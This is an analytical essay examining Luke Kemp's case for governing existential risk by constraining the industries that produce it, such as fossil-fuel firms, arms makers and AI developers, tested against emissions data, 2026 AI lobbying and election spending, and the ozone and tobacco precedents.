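# Should existential-risk governance target the industries that produce risk rather than the technologies?

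## What does Kemp argue, and which approach is he arguing against?

Existential-risk governance covers the laws, treaties and institutions that governments use to try to keep humanity from destroying itself. Researchers and governments have mostly addressed one danger at a time, for example through treaties for nuclear weapons and safety research for artificial intelligence (AI). Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), argues that they should instead target the organisations he calls "agents of doom", the big technology companies, arms makers and fossil-fuel industry that create the dangers.

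The dispute depends partly on the technical meaning of "existential". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers did the most to found the field, wrote in 2002 that an existential risk is one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he explained that fulfilling this potential meant, above all, reaching and keeping "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. By that definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it stopped inventing before then, even if it lived on in comfort for a billion years. The philosopher Toby Ord defined existential risk more loosely in *The Precipice* (2020), as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent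 dystopia. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category. Its definitions vary but centre on a very large loss of life worldwide (a tenth of humanity, in some versions), whether or not the survivors recover.

A hazard is only one component of a risk. Kemp used the example of a tsunami to explain this on a Mongabay podcast, *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025). The wave is the hazard, living in its path is exposure, having no defences is vulnerability, and failing to run away is a bad response.

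### One danger at a time

The field's best-known books tend to discuss hazards one at a time, including engineered pandemics, artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), nuclear war, climate change and asteroid strikes. Cremer and Kemp (2024) made this observation in *Democratising Risk*, a critique that had circulated since 2021. Ord assigns each hazard a probability. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about one in a thousand, and the total risk over the next century at one in six, with AI the largest contributor. This hazard-centred approach is attractive because deflecting an asteroid and stopping a laboratory leak require different experts and equipment, and a funder with a fixed budget needs some way to decide which to pay for.

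These researchers often recommend better technology and seldom recommend less of it, partly because of Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless technological development stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability. If that is right, banning a technology does little more than delay it. But governments can still influence the order in which inventions arrive, and order matters because a new kind of vaccine is much more useful before an engineered pandemic than after it. This is the reasoning behind "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the safer ones arrive first. The usual example of a technology to speed up is aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want. Ord takes this approach. Cremer and Kemp point out that he ranks AI as the century's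 largest danger and grants that slowing or halting it would help, yet recommends research on aligned AI over moratoria or transparency rules.

Bostrom's definition also discourages giving up a dangerous line of research for good. It counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so giving up the research may not count as safety. Cremer and Kemp call this a trap, because humanity must either build the dangerous technologies or fail by definition. They overstate the problem, which arises only if humanity gives up the technologies permanently. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His reasoning therefore leaves room for any pause in AI development that anyone has proposed.

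Some writers did consider people as well as technologies. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Phil Torres complained that scholars had catalogued dangerous technologies but neglected their potential users. Torres set out to classify the users who could cause a catastrophe by malice or by mistake, including apocalyptic terrorists. But Torres uses "agent" to mean someone who obtains a powerful technology and misuses it, and gives little attention to the industry that made it.

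Who is blamed for catastrophic risk affects which remedies are proposed. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considers, among other cases, a discovery that would put weapons of mass destruction within easy reach of individuals. The remedy he describes is preventive policing backed by worldwide real-time surveillance, possibly with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear. Cremer and Kemp reply that the main creators of catastrophic hazards are military-industrial complexes, enormous technology firms and powerful states, and that these groups often control the surveillance.

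### Where the hazards come from

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant school the "techno-utopian approach". Their main criticism is that it treats threats as coming from outside politics, produced by technical progress that nobody steers or can stop. An analyst who assumes this has little reason to ask who paid for a technology, who profits from it or who could have refused to build it. The remaining options are to prepare for the hazard or to release a safer alternative first.

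They discuss a more careful version of the inevitability claim, which they call military-economic adaptationism. On this view, competition between states selects for any technology that confers a strong strategic advantage, because states that decline to build it lose ground. They answer with two historical cases. Early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, but factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in cities, next to a large and desperate workforce. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention then prohibited hostile modification of the environment, and research seems to have dwindled. These cases count against the idea that technology can develop along only one path, but neither shows a state giving up a weapon it believed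 to be decisive, which is the case that matters for adaptationism.

Their attack on differential technological development lands better. They ask how anyone could know, years or decades ahead, which uninvented technologies will turn out to be dangerous, and why delicately hastening some and slowing others across the whole world should be more feasible than an outright ban. People who dismiss bans as unrealistic do seem to hold their own proposal to a gentler standard. (A ban needs some of the same foresight, since somebody has to decide what to ban.)

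It is harder to say how much of the field this describes. Cremer and Kemp present the techno-utopian approach as an ideal type, which individual authors share to varying degrees. They also hedge their main criticism, writing that the approach "often appears to assume" that threats come from outside. They infer this assumption largely from what the well-known books leave out.

They also complain that the field equates risk with hazard. Kemp (2023) makes the strongest version of this claim in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*: "No single hazard is an existential risk." He illustrates it with a hypothetical extinction. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, and NATO sprays reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool it. The spraying inflames international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. The nuclear winter that follows knocks out the spraying system, so the suppressed warming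 returns within decades. A modified smallpox virus escapes from a hastily evacuated laboratory, and the survivors can't rebuild industry because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone. The last human being dies near Dunedin, New Zealand, malnourished and scarred by smallpox, and her death is hard to attribute to any one hazard on the usual list. Kemp also gives a real example on a smaller scale. The Maya city of Caracol showed few signs of trouble during one drought, but went through a rapid and lasting crisis during another of similar severity, by which time war and inequality had divided the city.

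Even if risk is more than hazard, Kemp needs a further argument to show that governance should target the companies that produce risk. If vulnerability decided Caracol's fate, a government worried about AI might do best to strengthen its hospitals, power grids and food reserves and leave the AI industry alone.

### The argument, step by step

He gives it in about a page of the 2023 chapter. In order, it runs:

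1. For every catastrophic hazard that humans create, a few powerful producers bear most of the responsibility.
2. Those producers have played a leading part in thwarting society's responses.
3. Different risks, and the different components of risk, often share common drivers, so striking at the shared roots works better in the long run than grappling with each symptom.
4. Reducing risk will therefore mean curtailing the producers' political power.
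5. Having so few targets should make intervention easier, and success could also make the world more equal.

Kemp's argument depends mostly on the claim about thwarted responses. The makers of the hazard also affect another component of risk, the response, so a country can't simply become more resilient and ignore them, because any serious rule still has to get past the people it would cost money. Kemp made a more general version of this argument on another podcast, The Great Simplification (2025). Historians wonder why failing societies ignored the warning signs, and he thinks the "pretty obvious answer" is oligarchy. As wealth concentrates, he argues, so does decision-making power, and it ends up with people who are sheltered from the coming disaster and benefit from the status quo.

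Kemp supports some steps of his argument better than others. He documents the climate case at length, since the chapter is about ecological breakdown. When he extends the claim about producers to all man-made hazards, he cites only his own 2021 article for BBC Future, "Agents of doom: Who is creating the apocalypse and why". A notice from CSER quotes the article's thesis, that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". For the common drivers, he cites a framework for assessing climate risk. The chapter therefore mostly asserts, rather than argues, that what it says about fossil fuel companies also applies to arms and AI companies.

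There is also some tension between the steps of Kemp's argument. Kemp holds that producers have been strong enough to defeat past efforts at control, but also that they are easy targets because there are so few of them. An industry with few producers is easier to find and inspect, but it can also organise more easily, and Kemp doesn't weigh these effects against each other in the chapter.

Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification, raised a different difficulty. Fossil-fuel companies are "the pushers", he said, but "we're the users", and people in rich countries like what the fuel does for them. Kemp answered with the example of the chemical manufacturers 3M and DuPont, which he said knew in the 1970s that the long-lasting compounds known as PFAS might cause cancer. The example does not really address Hagens's point, because those companies' customers had no idea what was in the products,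 whereas people who still drive to work have read about climate change for thirty years. Kemp gives a more direct answer in his chapter, where he says ExxonMobil and others deliberately spread the idea that everyone is to blame. That idea could still be partly true, even though it serves oil companies' interests. Where demand is strong, a policy that constrains only producers will meet resistance from voters as well as lobbyists.

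### What *Goliath's Curse* adds

Kemp (2025) takes the argument much further back in *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse that covers some 5,000 years of states and a good deal of prehistory. He replaces the word "civilisation" with "Goliath", meaning a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He thinks Goliaths arose where three conditions met: people depended on a resource such as grain, which rulers could see, steal and store; a small group could monopolise the best weapons; and the land was hard to leave. Over time each Goliath grew more unequal. Rival elites fought for a limited number of high positions, corruption spread, conquest and farming brought in less for more effort, and eventually a drought, a war or a disease destroyed a society that might once have survived it. On this account, today's world is a single global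 Goliath, and the book's publisher, Penguin, names its ruling institutions as the fossil-fuel industry, big tech and military-industrial complexes.

On Kemp's view, a government that deals with a hazard but not with what drives it will soon face another hazard. Arms races are one such driver. In 1950, he writes, there was one well-known global risk, nuclear weapons. Diplomacy in the 1980s set out to cut the stockpiles by around 80 per cent, which he welcomes, but it didn't stop them from growing again or prevent countries from starting new races in algorithms and killer drones.

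The same history poses a problem for targeting producers. Kemp traces competing companies and countries to human psychology, especially the desire for status, and to the environmental changes that let it go unchecked. If these are the root causes, AI companies are symptoms too, and breaking them up would leave those causes in place. This helps explain why most of his remedies are ways of spreading power in general, and only some act on the producers directly.

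Citizens' juries come closest. A jury of people chosen by lot, briefed by experts and given time to deliberate, would sit alongside a company's board, and major decisions would need the approval of both. Kemp asked Mongabay to imagine a jury deciding in 1945 whether to test the first atomic bomb. The jurors would learn that the physicist Edward Teller had calculated a very small chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that Nazi Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb. Kemp says they would of course refuse. Perhaps they would, but he doesn't mention that the war with Japan was still going on, and jurors who knew that might have found the decision much harder. Cremer and Kemp count powerful states among the agents of doom, so the state can hardly be the only regulator, and juries do address that problem.

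Kemp would also cap personal wealth at $10 million, alongside wealth taxes and a global minimum wage, because he thinks economic power spills over into political power, as billionaires find ways to rig the political system or take over the media. He concedes that this would need a critical mass of countries, probably including at least one powerful one such as the United States. He also asks individuals not to work for weapons manufacturers, fossil-fuel companies or big tech, which he describes as "directly both contributing to and profiting from the apocalypse and collapse".

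Reviewers have found Kemp's diagnosis stronger than his proposals. The Irish Times (2025) called the programme "far too vague to inspire much confidence", and Resilience's *‘Goliath’s Curse’* (2026) praised the history but complained that Kemp fails to identify the path people need to take. For a regulator, the complaint is fair. Kemp's wealth cap and career advice aren't policies on AI companies. His jury proposal is, but someone would still have to decide which companies need a jury, which decisions count as major and what happens when jury and board disagree. Kemp's own view is that technical know-how was never the obstacle and that "the problem is power".

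### How far "rather than" goes

Kemp opposes relying on technical fixes in place of political control, and producers matter to him chiefly because he thinks they are the reason political control keeps failing. He still sees a place for work on particular hazards. In *Goliath's Curse* he calls the search for technical solutions, such as controllable AI, "useful yet short-termist", and Cremer and Kemp say they don't recommend ending the study of hazards. He also treats technologies as a political matter. Cremer and Kemp repeatedly raise bans and moratoria, which are one way of constraining the companies that make a technology, and the 2023 chapter lists less surveillance and disinformation among the benefits of not rushing AI. According to The Irish Times, the book urges voters to elect leaders who will scrap nuclear weapons, tech monopolies and the use of fossil fuels, a list in which only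 the monopolies are producers.

Mainstream researchers can fairly reply that they have studied developers and their incentives for years. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in which teams can gain speed by skimping on safety. They found that adding teams, or letting them know more about one another's progress, can raise the danger. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety, and looked at how they might cooperate instead. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group, possibly including the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize power. Kemp has a very similar worry. The claim that the field sees only hazards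 was probably exaggerated in 2021, and it fits the research on AI less well now.

Kemp partly accepts the overlap. He told The Great Simplification that his Goliaths resemble what others call multipolar traps, in which every competitor does something harmful because it expects the rest to do it anyway, and added that he thinks only Goliaths fall into them. But the two accounts differ on what keeps a dangerous industry going. In the race models, developers are stuck and would be better off if someone could restrain them all at once. In Kemp's account, producers benefit from the danger and use their political power to protect that benefit. A company that is only stuck in a race should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, while one of Kemp's agents of doom would lobby against it.

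## Is risk produced by a few organisations that obstruct regulation?

Kemp's argument depends on two factual claims: that a few producers bear most of the responsibility for each man-made danger, and that they have blocked attempts to control it. The fossil-fuel industry has obstructed regulation, but it is less concentrated than Kemp's figures suggest. The producers of nuclear weapons are mostly governments. AI has only a few leading developers, and in 2026 they and their investors spent heavily on both sides of the fight over regulation.

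### Fossil fuels

In his 2023 chapter, Kemp uses emissions figures to support the claim that risk production is concentrated. Ten countries account for over 75 per cent of cumulative emissions. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest 1 per cent of people accounted for 15 per cent of emissions and the richest 10 per cent for 52 per cent. These figures measure emissions by countries and consumers, not companies, so someone relying on them alone might target rich countries or frequent flyers rather than oil companies.

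The best source on companies is the *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* from InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate influence on climate policy. It attributes over half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2024 to 32 companies, down from 38 five years earlier. For fossil fuels, it multiplies each producer's output of oil, gas and coal, taken mostly from the company's own reports, by the carbon each fuel releases when burned, then adds the producer's own emissions, such as flared gas and leaking methane. It calculates cement emissions separately, from the limestone.

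A regulator could keep track of 32 companies, but each is responsible for only a small share of emissions. Saudi Aramco, the largest, accounts for 4.3 per cent of the total and ExxonMobil for 1.6 per cent. If a government closed ExxonMobil, most of its customers would buy their fuel from another company. The ten largest companies are all state-owned. State-owned companies account for a little over half of global emissions, and investor-owned ones for less than a quarter. Curtailing the producers' political power, as Kemp wants, would therefore mostly mean confronting the governments of countries such as Saudi Arabia, China and Russia. His account fits the past better, since Chevron, ExxonMobil, BP and Shell all rank among the top nine in the totals going back to 1854.

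A well-known objection to this method of counting is that the share assigned to producers depends on the decision to count emissions where the fuel is extracted. Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the fuel, and the rest come from the producers' own operations. An accountant could attribute the carbon dioxide from a car in Ohio to the United States, to the driver or to the company that pumped the oil, and all three methods would count much the same emissions.

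Defenders of the producer count can reply that the companies helped sustain demand for fuel by fighting the policies that would have reduced it. Some courts and legislatures have also accepted the method. InfluenceMap describes a German case in which a Peruvian farmer sued the energy company RWE over the danger from melting glaciers. The court dismissed the claim in May 2025 but accepted that a company could in principle be liable for climate damage. A New York law uses a formula to convert each large company's sales into emissions, as part of a scheme to recover $75 billion from the industry.

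I think the more useful reply is a practical one.

A regulator can choose where to act without first settling who is to blame. Measuring fuel at mines and wells is far easier than measuring emissions at a billion exhaust pipes, so it is convenient to regulate fuel producers, but that doesn't show that they bear most of the responsibility.

The evidence of obstruction is much stronger. Kemp draws on historians who have documented it over many years, including Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The fossil fuel industry paid scientists and firms to confuse the public about climate science, and set up fake community groups. Several companies suppressed their own staff's research. Starting in the 1980s, Exxon coordinated a campaign through IPIECA, the industry's environmental association, to discredit the science and stop international climate policy.

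The campaigns may also have affected the science itself. Beard and Kemp (2024) argue in *Existential Change* that decades of attack gave climate scientists a reason to be cautious and to avoid studying the worst cases. Kemp's chapter cites a survey in which over 60 per cent of UN climate report authors expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, while less than 10 per cent of the mentions of temperature in those reports referred to warming that high. Beard and Kemp also give other reasons for the gap, including that extreme warming is harder to model.

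Companies still lobby against climate policy. InfluenceMap, which grades their lobbying from A+ to F, gives ExxonMobil a D and Chevron a D-. State-owned companies do no better, but they lobby less openly, and their owners can obstruct policy directly. At the UN climate summit in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a plan to move away from fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India were among those that blocked it. Each of those four governments controls one of the world's five highest-emitting companies.

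Kemp goes further and says that delay has been "primarily due to one key factor", the industry and the wealthy people who benefit from it. The historical record shows that the companies tried hard to delay action, probably with some success, but we can't tell from it how much faster governments would have moved without them, given that voters like cheap fuel and countries had already built their power stations and roads around it.

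### Nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of the warheads. Ownership is extremely concentrated among states, but Kemp's case for targeting an "arms complex" depends on how much the companies matter.

In the United States, Northrop Grumman is building the new Sentinel intercontinental missile and the B-21 bomber, General Dynamics builds the Columbia-class submarines, and Lockheed Martin makes the Trident missiles that the submarines will carry. BAE Systems builds Britain's missile submarines. These companies have a large financial interest in the weapons, but a government decides how many to buy, pays for them, owns them and decides whether to use them. A missile builder can't sell a nuclear missile to anyone without its government's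 consent, whereas an oil company can look for new customers when a government loses interest.

The contractors Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics each report spending roughly $10 million a year lobbying the federal government, although their disclosures don't show how much of that concerns nuclear weapons. Their allies in Congress include a coalition of senators from states with missile bases, formed to defend the land-based missiles. In 2024 the Pentagon put the cost of the Sentinel missile programme at about $141 billion, 81 per cent above the earlier estimate, but continued with it. Lobbying may well help explain why such programmes are hard to cancel.

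Industry obstruction explains much less about why states want nuclear weapons or reject treaties. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the 2017 treaty that bans the weapons. China and North Korea, which have no private contractors lobbying a legislature, have been expanding their arsenals. Weapons makers have also lost some important fights. Edward Teller, who co-founded the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, testified against the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

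Kemp can answer that he and Cremer count powerful states among the agents of doom. This supports the claim that a few organisations produce the risk, but it makes his proposal less distinctive. When the producer is a state, constraining it means arms control, which governments have practised since the 1960s and which the hazard-centred approach already recommends.

### How concentrated is AI?

The claim that a few organisations produce the risk fits AI better than oil. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, an American non-profit that works on election law, names OpenAI and Anthropic as the chief rivals in developing advanced models, with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX (which now owns xAI) also competing. Most of them depend to some degree on one chipmaker, Nvidia. Chinese developers are some months behind, and many of them publish models that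 anyone can download, which complicates any plan to regulate a few American companies.

Whether those developers are responsible for the danger is a separate question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put something close to it to 272 specialists from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study. Participants answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and could change their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

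The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. They gave the highest probabilities to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 per cent, and to weapons and cyberattacks, at 21 per cent. Assuming companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent. One of the five was the concentration of power among those who control AI, which is close to Kemp's concern.

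These numbers are less alarming than they seem because the threshold for a catastrophe was low. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would qualify, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion in damage. Many of the qualifying outcomes would fall far short of a global catastrophe as Kemp or Ord uses the term. The participants were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such people tend to give higher odds of disaster than forecasters with good track records.

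The experts mostly agreed about who is responsible. They gave the developers of general-purpose AI a median score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks, and gave much lower scores to users and the public, whom they considered the most vulnerable. This partly supports Kemp. But the experts gave governments and regulators equally high scores, and the question combined who causes the harm, who can prevent it and who ought to prevent it. A group could therefore score highly because it can and should prevent a harm, even if it doesn't cause it.

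### AI money in politics

Kemp would expect AI companies to fight regulation. In the November 2026 US midterms, some money from the AI industry was spent opposing regulation and some was spent supporting it.

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the best-funded super PAC on the industry's side, wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, according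 to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*.

Campaign Legal Center treats all this as one industry buying influence, and counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors. But the two networks were buying opposite things. By Gage's figures, super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the side that wants light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. (Some of the latter drew on teachers' unions and Democratic donors as well as AI money.)

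Leading the Future's spending achieved little. In June, it spent more than $8.1 million in a Democratic primary in New York against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". By Gage's count, the network entered three competitive races in the general election and lost all of them. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the network had reported no new donations in the third quarter.

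The results don't prove that voters punished the industry. Democrats won by a landslide, so Republicans backed by AI money mostly lost, including those backed by Public First. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. He still expects Congress to pass a strong law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval for the most powerful models, partly because its members now have less reason to fear the industry's money. President Trump would have to sign the law.

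Companies can also obstruct a law after an election by lobbying, and their spending on lobbyists is growing. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). One campaigner told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The election figures contradict this, and the lobbying totals can't confirm it because they don't show what the companies asked for. So there is good evidence that some AI producers have tried to obstruct regulation, but much less that the industry as a whole has, or that it has succeeded as the oil companies did.

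### Why do AI executives warn about extinction?

Tobacco companies, and later oil companies, played down the dangers of their products, but several leaders of AI companies have publicly warned about theirs. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and in May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public letter on the risk of extinction.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that the warnings of extinction are a strategy. In early 2023, politicians were discussing documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In Kayser-Bril's account, talk of extinction made those harms look small and made it seem that only the companies understood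 their systems well enough to control them. None of the executives who had called for a moratorium observed one. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning and moments later praised the companies' voluntary rules. Within months she was pushing to weaken the Act.

The other reading is that the executives believe their own warnings. Bostrom and other researchers with no AI company to protect were writing about the danger before OpenAI existed, so the industry didn't invent the idea. An executive who believed the warnings might still refuse to pause alone, fearing that a less careful rival would take the lead. The broken moratorium therefore fits both readings, and so does the timing, since 2023 was also when the public first saw what the new models could do. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan and thinks executives more likely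 noticed how well the message worked.

A better test is what companies do when a warning starts to hurt their interests. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* accuses them of calling themselves "pro-regulation" throughout 2023, then changing their position as the political mood shifted. Anthropic's $40 million and its short delay to training its next model are evidence to the contrary. Neither is decisive, because strict rules can also protect a large company from smaller competitors, which is one argument Leading the Future's backers make against regulation. Stronger evidence would be a company backing a specific law that cost it more than its rivals, or accepting strict rules on discrimination and deepfakes as well as on extinction.

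Private documents would help most, as they did with the oil companies, whose own research contradicted their public statements. If AI executives were mocking the idea of extinction in private while warning about it in public, Kayser-Bril would be right. The little that has come out suggests otherwise. In a 2015 email made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman, now the company's chief executive, told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Altman seems to have believed in the race to develop AI before there was a company to defend, although the email doesn't show what he or anyone else was thinking in 2023.

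## Has constraining producers worked against other dangers?

The few producers that Kemp wants to target would be easy to find, but they could also easily organise against regulation. Governments have faced this problem before with ozone-depleting chemicals, tobacco and chemical weapons. Cremer and Kemp give a fourth example, weather modification.

### Why small industries lobby well

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies can often defeat millions of consumers. Suppose a new rule would cost an industry of four equal companies $100 million a year, and a $10 million campaign would stop it. Each company would save $25 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. Now suppose the rule would save ten million consumers $10 each. They have just as much at stake in total, but no consumer will spend much to save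 $10, and each can hope that somebody else will do the work.

Large groups do sometimes organise, but Olson argues that their members need another reason to join. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with journals and help against malpractice suits, which gave it the members and money to lobby. Industries are often small enough to organise without such benefits. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members.

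He thought industries do best on narrow questions, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, when they are usually the only organised group that cares. On questions that divide a whole country, they also have to fight trade unions and other large organisations, and they can lose. American businesses failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws. Oliver (2014), in *Paradox of group size*, adds that a larger group has more resources and more people who might contribute. For example, women and African Americans have built much larger movements in the United States than Armenian Americans have. So a concentrated industry will probably resist constraints, but it may lose once the public takes an interest.

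Olson's reasoning also implies that a company has as much reason to lobby for a rule that would make it richer as to lobby against one that would make it poorer.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The chemical company DuPont had over half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

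At first DuPont behaved much as Kemp would expect. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company urged Congress to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider restrictions in 1980, DuPont helped organise an alliance of producers and users to resist them.

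But CFCs were becoming a poor business. Johnson Wax had announced in 1975 that it would stop using them in its sprays, other brands followed, and the government then banned most aerosol uses. This left American producers with too many factories, and prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont's scientists had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but the company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers wouldn't pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

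After British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, DuPont expected strict rules at home. An international limit would bind its European rivals too and create a market for substitutes, which DuPont expected to sell at five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. DuPont was one of fewer than half a dozen major producers and was well placed to compete with the others. In 1986 it announced support for international limits.

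The following year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs. The treaty lists chemicals and doesn't name any company. It binds states, which must control the producers and importers in their territory. Later amendments added more chemicals and turned the cuts into a phase-out. They also banned trade in the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made moving a factory abroad less attractive. Richer countries had contributed nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023 to help poorer ones comply, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*.

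DuPont's support had limits. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company. Twenty days later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The producers had a great deal of influence over how fast the world could replace CFCs. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) points out that governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they relied on the chemical industry to tell them what was feasible. DuPont alone committed over $45 million to the search for substitutes in 1989. But it didn't get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons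 (HCFCs), the less harmful substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. Electronics makers found ways to clean circuit boards with water, or to avoid cleaning them, so they no longer needed DuPont's solvents.

Production of ozone-depleting substances in 2024 was 99.45 per cent below the baseline, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). It fell from about 1.9 million tonnes to under 11,000, with tonnages weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys.

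That figure leaves out chemicals used up as ingredients for other products, which the treaty exempts. In 2024 countries reported making almost 596,000 tonnes of substances they had officially phased out, 93 per cent of it for this purpose. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that much more escapes than the very small amount negotiators had assumed. About 3.6 per cent leaks out, partly during the manufacture of the substitutes, according to Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*. At current levels, the leaks would delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years, to around 2073.

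One family of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, doesn't harm ozone but does warm the climate, and in 2016 governments had to extend the treaty to cover 18 of them. Kemp could fairly say that this is what happens when governments deal with one hazard at a time. But they could fix the mistake by adding to the treaty's list, without first breaking the industry's political power.

### Tobacco

Tobacco companies had much less to gain from regulation than DuPont, which could sell a different refrigerant to the same customers. A person who quits smoking may never buy from a tobacco company again, though e-cigarettes have changed this somewhat. The industry spent decades disputing the science and lobbying against controls, and governments eventually wrote a treaty on the assumption that it would keep doing so.

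The World Health Organization's member states adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and more than 180 countries and other parties have joined. Under Article 5.3, governments must protect their tobacco-control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 recommend that officials meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, and do so openly. They also recommend that governments refuse partnerships with the industry, give it no special tax breaks and prevent conflicts of interest.

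This rule comes closer than any other international rule to Kemp's aim of curtailing producers' political power. It restricts a named industry's influence, whatever that industry sells. But the duty falls on governments, not companies, and applies only "in accordance with national law". Because the rule leaves companies free to lobby, it works only if officials refuse to cooperate.

Many governments still cooperate with the tobacco industry. The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which civil-society groups compile from public evidence, covered 90 countries in 2023 and found interference in all of them. More countries had got worse since the previous edition than had improved. The groups campaign against the industry, so their scores aren't neutral, but some conflicts of interest are plain. China's state monopoly makes more than two-fifths of the world's cigarettes and shares its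 leadership with the agency that regulates tobacco. Japan's government owns about a third of Japan Tobacco. Both countries have joined the tobacco-control treaty. Uganda went further than most and wrote protections against industry interference into a 2015 law. British American Tobacco challenged the law in court and lost in 2019.

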